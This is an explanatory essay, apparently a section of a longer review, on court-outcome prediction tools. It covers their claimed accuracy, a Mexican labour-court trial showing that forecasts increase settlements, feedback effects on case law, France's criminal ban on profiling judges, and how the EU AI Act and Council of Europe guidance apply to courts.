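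People acted on predictions of how courts would rule long before there were computers. Holmes's clients paid for predictions so that they could stay out of court, and in Priest and Klein's account of settlement, both sides estimate the result before trial. If anticipation alone undermined judgment, it would have done so long ago. Markou therefore needs to show that software changes something important, perhaps by giving everyone the same forecast or by leading people to trust it more than a lawyer's.

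*Griggs* shows how that could happen. If the workers had believed a forecast based on earlier decisions and given up, the Supreme Court might not have had the chance to change the law. A lawyer in 1970 could have given them the same advice, but lawyers disagree, and some take cases that most would refuse. One widely trusted tool could discourage all such plaintiffs at once, and the lack of new rulings would make its forecasts look more accurate than they are.

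The claim about freedom is less convincing. Someone who knows how a court is likely to treat a contract can plan accordingly, and Hart counts such guidance among the main things that legal rules provide. A forecast restricts that person only if someone else acts on it, such as an insurer that refuses cover or a lawyer who refuses the case. Markou's description fits best where judges follow the forecast, because it then settles the case before anyone has given reasons. Where judges decide for themselves, the effect depends on how many disputes the forecasts keep out of court.

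## Tools in practice and their effects on disputes

Lawyers, insurers and litigation funders can buy forecasts of court decisions, and a few courts have tried prediction tools. Information about what these products offer is easier to find than evidence of their accuracy. The evidence on how forecasts affect disputes is better, and most of it comes from a randomised trial in a Mexican labour court.

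### What the products deliver

Alexander (2023), in *Litigation Outcome Prediction, Access to Justice, and Legal Endogeneity*, calls LexisNexis's analytics more descriptive than predictive. They show, for example, how many cases of a certain kind a judge has handled, and the lawyer decides whether that record is a guide to the new case. Lex Machina, which LexisNexis owns, goes further and estimates how likely a judge is to grant a certain motion in a certain type of case.

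Such figures depend on complete records. Alexander cites a comparison in which legal research products gave counts ranging from nine to 32 for the summary judgment opinions Judge Barbara Lynn of Texas had issued in patent cases. If she had granted half of the motions, the 95% confidence interval around that rate would extend about 33 percentage points either way with nine opinions and 17 with 32. Two lawyers with different subscriptions could therefore get quite different impressions of the same judge.

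Pre/Dicta, launched in July 2022, forecasts rulings on motions to dismiss in federal lawsuits. The user enters a case number, and the software returns the likelihood that the judge will grant the motion and the expected time to a decision. According to Dewey B Strategic, a legal technology blog, the company profiled 750 federal judges and trained its algorithm on more than 50,000 motions. The inputs include the type of claim, the parties, their lawyers and the judge's background. Foley & Lardner's *Using AI to Predict How Judges Will Rule* lists the judge's law school, net worth and earlier career among about 120 data points.

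The software does not analyze the text of the complaint, so two complaints that make the same type of claim before the same judge, with similar parties and lawyers, should get about the same forecast, even if one omits an allegation the law requires. Lawyers can therefore get a forecast as soon as the case has a number, but they can't use it to learn how to improve the motion.

Pre/Dicta advertised "verified 86% accuracy" at its launch, and Pre/Dicta (2023) gives 85% for motions to dismiss across all 94 federal district courts. That would be 15 points better than always predicting a grant if judges granted 70% of the test motions, but 35 points better if they granted half. The score also depends on how the company counts motions that judges grant only in part, which are common when a complaint contains several claims.

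The company's founder, Dan Rabinowitz, says that accuracy falls by only three points for judges who have just joined the bench, because the software can compare them with similar judges (LawNext, *New Judicial Analytics Product Predicts Motion Outcomes with Claimed 86.7% Accuracy*, 2022). Foley & Lardner gives 81% for new judges, a drop of about five points. On either figure, a judge's own record adds little, so most of the accuracy must come from other information, which could include the parties, the law firms or how often such motions succeed.

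The 85% figure applies only to motions to dismiss. Pre/Dicta now covers four more types of motion, including summary judgment. For these, according to LawNext's *Litigation Prediction Platform Pre/Dicta Expands Into New Motion Types and Case Timelines* (2023), it models likely outcomes from profiles of judges, cases and courts but does not predict the ruling.

Blue J, a Canadian company, built its tax product on academic research into predicting tax cases. The user answers questions about the facts, such as who sets a worker's hours and who owns the tools, and the software estimates whether a court would treat the worker as an employee or a contractor. Answering these questions takes more effort than entering a case number, but the inputs are legally relevant facts, and a client can get a forecast before any dispute exists. Tax also suits prediction because its rules are fairly stable. But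 the answers come from the client, so the forecast depends on a court accepting the client's version of the facts.

### Tests outside the companies' own pages

The nearest academic comparison for Pre/Dicta is the 2021 study by McConnell and colleagues of motions in American state courts. Alexander reports that their best model was right 64.4% of the time, against a baseline of 50.1%. Pre/Dicta's claimed 85% is about 20 points higher, a gap that a better method or easier cases would have to explain. The gap does not show that the claim is false, because the study's motions came from tort and vehicle cases and its model worked from the text of the complaints.

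In the lawsuits that Lera and colleagues studied, information on judges and law firms added comparatively little to the forecasts once the model had the case record and the results of similar cases. Judges and lawyers may still matter, because their influence may already show in those results. Among cases of the same length, the forecasts also became no more certain as a case went on, so a client who pays for a new forecast after every filing may not get a clearer answer.

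A law firm's win rate can also mislead. Suppose a lawyer wins 80% of her cases because she turns away weak ones. Her name would predict success, but persuading her to take a weak claim wouldn't improve the client's chances. Alexander warns that a model may be relying on the lawyer's choice of cases rather than her skill.

In October 2017 the start-up CaseCrunch held a contest between its software and more than 100 commercial lawyers in London. Both predicted whether the UK's Financial Ombudsman would uphold complaints about mis-sold payment protection insurance. The software was right about 87% of the time and the lawyers less than two-thirds of the time. But the complaints were repetitive, the ombudsman is not a court, and most commercial lawyers rarely handle such cases. Software trained on past complaints would also have data on how often each kind succeeded. The result is good evidence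 that a model can predict the outcomes of routine complaints better than non-specialists can, but only weak evidence that it could do the same for court cases.

Earlier that year, judges at the French courts of appeal in Rennes and Douai tried Predictice, a program that used past judgments to estimate the chance of success and the likely compensation. The judges and the Ministry of Justice concluded that it added nothing useful to the tools the judges already had. One complaint was that the software treated words that happened to appear in judgments as reasons for the decisions. The trial tested whether judges found an early version helpful, not how often its forecasts were right, so it doesn't contradict the CaseCrunch result.

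Buyers can seldom test these tools properly themselves. Alexander points out that commercial tools are expensive or impossible to access, their inputs are often unclear and their algorithms are hidden. Kapoor and colleagues add that most organisations buy a standard product and lack the expertise to challenge the seller's figures. They cite a medical tool for predicting sepsis, for which the company Epic claimed 76–83% accuracy. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it before an independent evaluation put the figure at 63%, on a measure where guessing scores 50%. The tool suffered from leakage, because one of its inputs was whether a clinician had prescribed antibiotics, which often meant that the clinician had already diagnosed sepsis.

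Narrow tools may be easier to test. The US Social Security Administration, for instance, uses a simple model to look for mistakes in benefits decisions that could lead a court to send the case back, such as failing to address a medical condition the applicant raised. The claim and the decision contain everything needed to check for this mistake, whereas a forecast of a whole trial leaves out most of the evidence the judge will see.

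### Predictions inside courts

China has gone furthest in using prediction tools in courthouses. According to HKU Bulletin's *The Appeal of Machine Justice* (2021), Chinese courts have installed machines that show would-be litigants their estimated chances of success. Zhiyu Li and Benjamin Chen surveyed about 1,000 internet users and interviewed more than 100 people seeking legal aid, according to Judicature International's *How Technology is Changing Justice in China* (2021). They conclude that court technology is helping with backlogs and giving litigants cheaper ways to settle. Surveys and interviews can show how people regard the technology, but not whether the machines' forecasts are accurate.

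Some Chinese courts also use software that checks a judge's draft judgment. It identifies the main facts, finds earlier cases that share them and warns the judge if the proposed result is far from the usual one. In Jiangsu province, the warning can also reach the judge's supervisors. If sentences in similar theft cases ranged from eight to 14 months and a judge proposed 24, the warning might expose a mistake, or the case might have an unusual feature that the software missed. If judges cut such sentences to 14 months to avoid questions, later comparisons will contain fewer unusual sentences, and the software may start to flag drafts it would not have flagged before.

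South Korea's Supreme Court adopted a staged plan for judicial AI in December 2025. Its declared tasks include improving the sentencing system and assessing the risk of reoffending, which is different from predicting case outcomes. Choi and Oh (2026), in *Governing adjudication with AI*, reviewed Korean research on predicting judgments and found no study written jointly by an engineer and a lawyer, and no legal study that evaluated a Korean model. They recommend controlled access to court data and tests of simple, interpretable models before any deployment. They also recommend separate predictions for guilt, the applicable provision and the sentence. A model trained only on the sentences of convicted defendants, for example, cannot predict whether a defendant is guilty.

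Judges may feel pressure to follow a forecast even if no rule requires them to consult one. According to Stiglitz, US Chief Justice John Roberts said in March 2026 that deciding against a confident algorithm might take "a great deal of courage".

A court could go further and use the forecast as its decision, finding the defendant liable whenever the predicted chance of liability exceeds 50%. Casey and Niblett (2025) argue that this would severely disrupt settlement. If the injured warehouse worker has a 55% chance of winning $400,000, the claim is worth $220,000 on average, ignoring legal costs. Under the 50% rule, it would be worth the full $400,000. A claim with a 45% chance would fall from $180,000 to nothing. Moving the forecast from 45% to 55% would then be worth $400,000 to the worker, so both sides would have a strong reason to fight over the software's inputs.

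### What happened when Mexican workers saw a forecast

Sadka, Seira and Woodruff (2018), in *Information and Bargaining through Agents*, tested the effect of forecasts on real disputes in the Mexico City Labour Court. Most of its plaintiffs are dismissed workers who say their employers owe them severance pay. Both sides were overconfident. In the first phase of the experiment, workers put their chance of winning at 79% on average and employers' lawyers put theirs at 68%, which adds up to 147%. The researchers' model gave the workers a 41% chance.

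The researchers trained their models on concluded cases (5,005 for the later phases), using only information from the worker's initial claim, such as wage, working hours and years with the employer. They randomly chose which cases or hearing days would receive forecasts. In the first phase, each side received a sheet showing the probability of five possible outcomes and the expected payment for each, and an assistant spent about five minutes explaining it. Later versions were simpler. The third phase took place before the workers had hired a lawyer or filed a claim.

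| Group | Settled without a forecast | Settled with a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Ongoing cases | 6% | 11% |
| Ongoing cases, worker present | 19% | 35% |
| First hearings | 16% | 20% |
| First hearings, worker present | 27% | 41% |
| Workers who had not yet filed | 39% | 45% |

(The first four rows count settlements on the day of the hearing, and the last counts those within two months.)

The result for first hearings alone could be due to chance, but it closely matches the result for ongoing cases. About three and a half years later, when almost 90% of the cases had ended, the settlement rate was still 11 percentage points higher in cases where the worker had been present and received a forecast. The forecasts therefore led to additional settlements rather than just earlier ones.

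When the worker was absent, the forecast had almost no effect, even in the long run. The workers' lawyers apparently did not pass it on. Most workers had private lawyers, who typically charged about $100 to file a claim and took 30% of any payment. These lawyers asked for 86% more than public lawyers in comparable cases, but their clients recovered no more. A lawyer with many cases can also wait for a few large awards, while a dismissed worker may need money now. Forecasts sold only to lawyers may therefore do little for their clients.

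Workers attended only 18% of the hearings in the first two phases. Random assignment makes the comparison fair among those who came, but workers who stayed away may have differed from them and might not have reacted in the same way.

Forecasts probably lead to extra settlements by bringing the two sides' expectations closer together. Stiglitz cites a 2025 experiment by Benjamin Chen and Anthony Niblett, who found that forecasts of legal outcomes narrow differences in expectations. In the forklift dispute, a trial is worth its cost only if the two sides' estimates differ by more than 25 points, so a forecast that cut the gap from 40 points to 10 would make room for a deal.

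Who buys the forecast also matters. *Demand for Artificial Intelligence in Settlement Negotiations* analyses a forecast that removes most of the doubt about a trial's outcome. A party that buys one will reveal a favourable forecast and hide an unfavourable one, so the other side can treat silence as a sign that the forecast was unfavourable. Both sides then know the likely outcome. If they foresee this and start with the same expectations, they may as well settle without paying for the forecast. They have a reason to buy it if they start with different expectations, as the Mexican workers and employers did.

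Lera and colleagues found that moderately predictable cases settled most often, at over half, compared with about a quarter of the most predictable cases. Some highly predictable cases may end without a settlement because a defendant who is sure to lose doesn't respond or a judge dismisses a hopeless claim. However, part of this pattern follows from how the study measured predictability, because settlement is one of the outcomes whose uncertainty it measured.

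### How a forecast changes the next model's data

Suppose workers sue the company that wrote a forklift's braking software. They have won ten of the 100 claims decided so far, so a model estimates that the next worker has a 10% chance of winning $400,000. The worker's lawyer would pay the $50,000 cost of the case and keep a third of any award. The lawyer's expected fee is about $13,000, far less than the cost. The case is worth taking only if the chance of winning is above 37.5%.

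If every lawyer trusts this forecast, nobody sues. Suppose new judges would allow 40% of the claims. Lawyers should then take them, but they don't learn of the change because there are no new decisions. When the company retrains its model, the data still contain only the same 100 claims, so the forecast stays at 10%.

Settlement can keep the remaining test cases from reaching judgment. A defendant facing hundreds of similar claims, whether a software company or an employer accused of discrimination, has good reason to settle the one it might lose. The claimant may do well, but the next model will have no ruling from that case in its training data.

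Alexander calls the result legal endogeneity, meaning that past decisions determine which claims lawyers bring, and those claims determine which decisions courts can make. Her example is *Elisa B. v. Superior Court*, in which a woman sought child support from her former female partner for twins conceived by artificial insemination during their relationship. California's statute referred to a mother and a father, and no court in the state had decided such a case. In 2005 the California Supreme Court drew on several loosely related precedents and held that the former partner had to pay.

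Alexander doubts that a prediction tool would have given the claim much chance of success, partly because the systems of the time were poor at reasoning by analogy. That reason is now outdated, since current language models can find and compare distant precedents. But a model that can construct the winning argument must still estimate whether judges will accept it, and it may have no earlier decision to learn from.

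The same thing can happen without software. In interviews from 2014 and 2015, Alexander and two colleagues found that employment lawyers were moving from discrimination claims, which they thought were hard to win, to claims for unpaid wages. Even people with good discrimination claims struggled to find a lawyer. A forecast based on past results could reinforce that habit, or break it if the forecast showed that lawyers had been too pessimistic about a type of claim. Reliable forecasts might also let a firm fill most of its caseload with safe cases and use the income to take a few risky ones.

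Stiglitz thinks the danger is that law will develop more slowly, not that it will stop developing. Thurgood Marshall argued *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 case that ended legal segregation in American public schools, but even he had doubted that the Supreme Court was ready to overrule its earlier approval of segregation. A model would probably have predicted defeat, but the lawyers went ahead because they wanted to change the law. A forecast of defeat is more likely to stop smaller cases, since few people would finance an unpromising lawsuit to establish a minor distinction. Yet courts mostly develop the law through such distinctions between one set of facts and another.

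Stiglitz also describes a possible correction. With fewer decisions to learn from, models become less accurate, people misjudge their chances, and more disputes go to court. The new decisions then improve the models. This may not happen quickly, and in the braking-software example it wouldn't happen at all while everyone believed the 10% figure.

Alexander suggests giving unusual winning cases extra weight in training. This would raise the forecasts for new kinds of claim, but it would make the probabilities less accurate for clients deciding whether to pay for a lawsuit. A tool could instead report that it has few comparable cases and leave the lawyer to judge the argument. Alexander also proposes that lawyers never reject a client based on a forecast alone, and that government agencies bring worthwhile cases that private lawyers avoid.

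### People who cannot afford advice

Without a forecast, many people would get no legal advice. Alexander cites a 2017 survey in which 71% of low-income American households had faced a civil legal problem in the past year, and 86% of those problems received inadequate help or none. Some rural counties in Georgia have no resident lawyer. A cheap forecast could tell a tenant whether an eviction is worth contesting, or help a legal aid office decide where a few hours of a lawyer's time would help most. The tenant would still need to file the right papers on time, so Alexander thinks courts may also have to simplify their procedures.

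Few prediction tools serve poor clients. State courts, which handle most evictions and debt claims, often keep their data in separate and poorly managed systems, and developers can make little money from these clients. Legal aid lawyers in Philadelphia use software that checks whether a client can have a criminal record erased and helps prepare the forms, but it applies fixed rules rather than predicting outcomes. Large firms have both the data and the financial incentive to use prediction tools. Morgan & Morgan, an American personal injury firm, uses its own records of settlements and court proceedings to evaluate new cases.

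This is unfortunate because forecasts may work best for the kinds of cases where the market for them is weakest. In the data that Lera and colleagues collected, state court cases were more predictable than federal ones, and cases between individuals were more predictable than those involving companies. Intellectual property disputes, for which companies already sell specialised tools, were among the least predictable.

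The Mexican trial is the best evidence that forecasts can help people directly. Two months after receiving a forecast, workers in the third phase were 7% less likely to report that they didn't have enough food or couldn't pay for basic services. Only 27% of the workers surveyed in the first phase had known that the law entitled them to 90 days' pay, so many had been making decisions with very little information.

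But the forecasts reflected what workers had recovered in past cases, which was on average about half of the legal minimum, because some could not prove wages paid in cash and many employers avoided paying even after losing. Sadka and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions carried over into their model's forecasts. A worker who needs to pay the rent may be right to accept a low offer based on such a forecast, but the low payment then becomes part of the data that a later model uses to estimate what similar claims are worth.

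## Rules on profiling judges and on prediction in courts

Pre/Dicta sells forecasts based on profiles of American federal judges. Selling the same product for French judges would be a crime in France, where the law allows courts to publish judges' names but forbids using those names to profile judges. European Union law instead regulates the tools that courts use and leaves most private forecasting alone.

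### The French ban

France decided in 2016 to put its court decisions online free of charge. Courts remove the names of the parties and other private individuals before publication, but normally keep the names of judges and court clerks. They hide a judge's name only if publishing it would threaten someone's safety or privacy.

In March 2019 the French parliament added a restriction to Article L111-13 of the Code de l'organisation judiciaire, which governs the civil and criminal courts. Nobody may reuse the identity data of judges or clerks with the purpose or effect of evaluating, analysing, comparing or predicting their professional practices, "real or supposed". Terlier, Forteza and colleagues proposed this wording in *Amendement no 1425* (2018), along with a matching rule for the administrative courts. They wanted to prevent rankings that label one judge as harsher than another, or as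 more likely to side with women than with men.

Because the ban covers effects as well as purposes, a company could break it without meaning to rate anyone. If a tool takes the judge's name as an input and gives the same claim different chances of success before different judges, it has compared those judges, even if its makers only wanted accurate forecasts.

The article applies the penalties from the criminal code's rules on personal data. The maximum is five years in prison and a €300,000 fine, the same as for collecting personal data unfairly. A company can face a fine five times as high.

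The Conseil constitutionnel, which reviews French laws against the constitution, upheld the ban on 21 March 2019. It accepted that profiling could lead to pressure on judges or to parties choosing their court strategically, and so distort the working of justice. It found no unjustified difference in treatment between litigants and no breach of the right to a fair procedure.

Much research remains lawful because it doesn't need judges' names. Anyone can still predict outcomes from the facts of a case, compare courts or study how rulings change over time. The ban also doesn't cover lawyers' names. Its wording makes no exception for a lawyer who reads a judge's earlier decisions before a hearing, but the Conseil said the ban targets profiling done by processing personal data, so such ordinary preparation is probably lawful.

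No prosecution under the ban appears to have been publicly reported in more than seven years. The Union syndicale des magistrats (2025), France's largest judges' union, complains that people can spread such profiles on social media despite the ban, but cites no case against anyone who did. The threat of prison may still have deterred companies and researchers. Without court rulings, they have to guess how far the ban extends.

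### Replacing names with pseudonyms

Zambrano's custody study, which found some evidence of judge-specific patterns, shows how a researcher can try to comply. Zambrano separated the parts of each judgment that identified the judges from the parts that contained the outcome. Software extracted the names from the first set and replaced each with a seven-letter French word, such as "Anatole" or "Gargote". A language model then extracted the outcomes from the second set. File names linked each outcome to a pseudonym, so the real names never appeared beside the results.

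This makes it harder to identify the judges, but not impossible. The paper gives each judge's city, first and last year in the data, and number of cases. Anatole, for instance, decided 457 cases in Nancy between 2007 and 2015. Someone with the original judgments could count the custody cases of each presiding judge there and probably find the match. Leaving out the cities would protect the judges better, but other researchers could no longer check whether a difference between two judges came from their courts.

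It is also debatable whether the method complies with the wording of the ban. The software had to read the names to group the rulings by judge, and the purpose was to compare and predict those judges' decisions. On a strict reading, the ban forbids that reuse of the names. The better argument for the method is that it prevents the ranking and pressure that worried the ban's sponsors and the Conseil, because nobody can rank or pressure a judge they can't identify.

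### Independence and public scrutiny

The main defence of the ban is that judges should decide cases without worrying about their statistics. The union says that a presiding judge in a criminal court can look lenient or severe even though the colleagues on the panel change at almost every hearing. The judge would face pressure over results that those colleagues had partly decided. The Strasbourg experiment with judges' surnames had the same weakness.

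The union's examples of harm are less relevant to profiling. After the press named one judge, a parent at a school confronted her about an acquittal. Someone else accosted a judge on holiday about immigration rulings. These incidents are a reason to worry about judges' safety, but neither seems to have involved a statistical profile, so they support hiding names more than banning analysis.

The main objection is that the ban hides inconsistency from the public. If two French judges differed as much as some of the Miami asylum judges did, a newspaper couldn't safely publish their names beside their figures. Even an anonymous comparison might be risky if the newspaper had used the names to calculate it. Local lawyers would still know the judges' reputations from experience, so the ban most disadvantages people who have no local lawyer to ask.

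The ban's sponsors presented it as a limit on the reuse of published decisions, so a court could still look for inconsistency in its own records. But the public would then depend on the court to investigate itself and disclose what it found. The ban prevents some unfair rankings, including those that reflect chance or a different mix of cases rather than a judge's attitude, but it also prevents sound comparisons because it applies regardless of the statistics' quality.

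Judges have disagreed about publishing names. *Rapport Cadiet to Article 33*, by pommedeterresautee, the creator of the judicial analytics site SupraLegem, describes the debate before the ban. One judges' union, the Syndicat de la magistrature, supported open data and opposed removing professionals' names, arguing that judges shouldn't hide. The official inquiry into open data considered the scoring of individual judges the real danger.

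### Proposals to remove the names

In 2025 a working group set up by the justice minister proposed going further. Ludet (2025), in *Rapport sur l’évolution de l’open data des décisions de justice*, reports near-unanimous support for removing the names of all judges, clerks and lawyers from the published decisions. Companies and researchers who needed fuller versions could get them under licence, for a fee. The ban on profiling would remain.

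Such a system would make casual profiling harder, but it would also give licensed users information that the public lacks. Independent researchers could no longer use the public files to repeat a study like Zambrano's. Courts could instead give each judge a permanent code, which would let anyone measure inconsistency without seeing a name. But trials are public, so a lawyer who knew the judge in one case could look up the code and find all of that judge's other decisions.

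The government put a similar measure in Article 10 of its 2026 criminal justice bill. An amendment in the Assemblée nationale describes it as hiding names both in the online decisions and in copies given to third parties. (The Senate had taken lawyers out of the measure, and this amendment sought to put them back.)

*Amendement n° 26* (K/Bidi, Castor and colleagues, 2026) proposed deleting the article, arguing that rich private companies could rebuild the missing information while citizens and independent researchers could not. Another amendment in the Assemblée nationale argued that anonymous judges are incompatible with a system that delivers justice in the name of the French people.

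The deputies adopted the deletion in June, but a joint committee of the two chambers then negotiated the final text, which the Senate adopted on 9 July. LCP's *Justice criminelle* (2026) reports that the Conseil constitutionnel upheld most of the law on 23 July, and the law took effect as Law 2026-651 of that date. The June vote alone therefore doesn't settle whether future decisions will include judges' names.

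### Courts under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes its main duties on systems intended for "high-risk" uses. Annex III lists these uses, and point 8 covers the administration of justice. It applies to systems that a judicial authority, or someone acting on its behalf, uses to help research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to a particular case. It also applies to similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration, when the result has legal effects for the parties.

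The list doesn't include outcome prediction by name, but it would very probably cover a forecast that a judge consults while deciding the forklift case, because the forecast helps the judge apply the law to the facts. It would not cover software that only removes names from judgments or handles messages between court staff.

The Act also exempts systems that perform a narrow task and don't materially influence the decision. One exemption covers software that detects departures from earlier decision patterns, provided it isn't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. A court might rely on this exemption to check old judgments for inconsistency. Software that warns judges before a judgment is final, like that used in some Chinese courts, would be harder to exempt. The exemptions don't apply to a listed system that profiles people, and a forecast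 built on a judge's past decisions arguably profiles that judge.

A law firm's own forecasting tool generally falls outside point 8, because the firm is neither a court nor acting for one. The injured worker's lawyer, the manufacturer's insurer and a litigation funder could use the software without taking on the duties a court would have. Yet the Mexican trial showed that a forecast can change how a dispute ends even if no judge sees the forecast.

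It is less clear how the rules would apply if a court gave the parties forecasts to encourage settlement. The parties would use the forecast, but the court would supply it as part of resolving their dispute. If a court took a product designed for law firms and used it to help decide cases, it could also become the product's legal "provider", with the duties of the company that made it.

Those duties begin before the system is in use. The provider must manage the system's risks, examine the training data for bias and document how the system works. The provider must also design the system to keep logs and allow human oversight, and state its accuracy in the instructions. But the Act doesn't require a comparison with the majority baseline, so a court could still find the stated accuracy hard to interpret.

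If a system keeps learning after its release, the provider must also reduce the risk that the system's biased outputs will distort what it learns next. This problem would arise if judges followed a tool's predictions and its makers retrained it on the judges' decisions. The duty may not cover a system that stays fixed between versions, but the general rules on data quality would still apply to each new training set.

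Before first using the system, the court, as the "deployer", must assess its effects on fundamental rights. The court must also assign trained people to oversee the system, monitor its operation, and tell people when it helps to make decisions about them. Anyone significantly affected by such a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. According to the Act's preamble, AI may support judges but must not replace them in making the final decision.

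These high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU's Digital Omnibus amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III. As of December 2026, a court can therefore still introduce a prediction tool without meeting them, though other laws, including those on data protection and fair trials, already apply.

### The Council of Europe's charter

The Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU, adopted an ethical charter on AI in judicial systems in December 2018. Its five principles cover fundamental rights, discrimination, the quality and security of data, transparency, and users' control over their choices. The charter isn't binding, but it deals with prediction more directly than the AI Act does.

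The charter encourages better tools for searching case law. It calls for more scientific study before tools are used to profile judges or predict court decisions. Its strongest reservations are about treating the mass of other judges' decisions as a norm that a judge should follow. Under the charter, a court could therefore help a judge find similar cases, but it shouldn't press the judge to copy the most common result.

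Newer guidance is broader. In February 2024, a Council of Europe working group advised judicial staff using generative AI to check its output and protect confidential information. The organisation's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature that September, requires states that join it to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when public authorities use AI.

### What courts can withhold

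Courts can also limit prediction by controlling the information models receive. Stiglitz thinks too little predictability leaves people unsure of their obligations, while too much reduces the flow of cases through which law develops. He suggests three ways for courts to adjust predictability.

The easiest option is to change when a court announces which judges will hear an appeal. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. names them about two months before oral argument, the Eighth Circuit about one month before, and the Fourth, Seventh and Federal Circuits only on the morning of argument. A model can't use the judges' identities until the court announces them, and forecasts of American asylum cases were noticeably less accurate without that information.

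Disclosing the judges' names late reduces public transparency only a little, because everyone still learns who decided the case. It harms the parties more, because they have less time to spot a judge's conflict of interest or prepare for that judge's known concerns, and they may miss a chance to settle. The Washington court moved its announcements earlier partly because it hoped that some parties would settle to avoid certain panels. Late disclosure doesn't work at the US Supreme Court, where all the justices normally sit.

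A court can also stop signing its opinions, so that models learn less about how each judge writes and reasons. This would hardly affect Stiglitz's own model, which learns from votes, briefs and oral arguments, but it would matter more for models that use the opinions themselves. The public could no longer hold a judge to the reasons that judge gave in an earlier case. Stiglitz also warns that unsigned opinions might change how judges decide, since judges may behave differently when they write for the institution than when they write under their own names.

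An unsigned opinion can still give full reasons. Withholding those reasons would make prediction harder, but Stiglitz doesn't propose that, because judges are expected to explain their decisions.

The most drastic way to limit the profiling of judges is to stop publishing dissents and individual votes. The EU's Court of Justice and the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, already publish neither. Stiglitz's dataset contains about 9,000 votes from roughly 1,000 Supreme Court decisions. If the court had published only the results, the model would have had about a ninth as many labels and no direct record of how the justices differ.

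The public would also no longer know whether a decision was unanimous or passed by one vote. Lawyers would lose the minority's arguments, which can show where a precedent is weak and sometimes persuade a later court to overrule it. Hiding the votes would make it much harder to study the judges, but models could still predict many results from the facts and the court's earlier rulings, as the Strasbourg models do without using individual votes.
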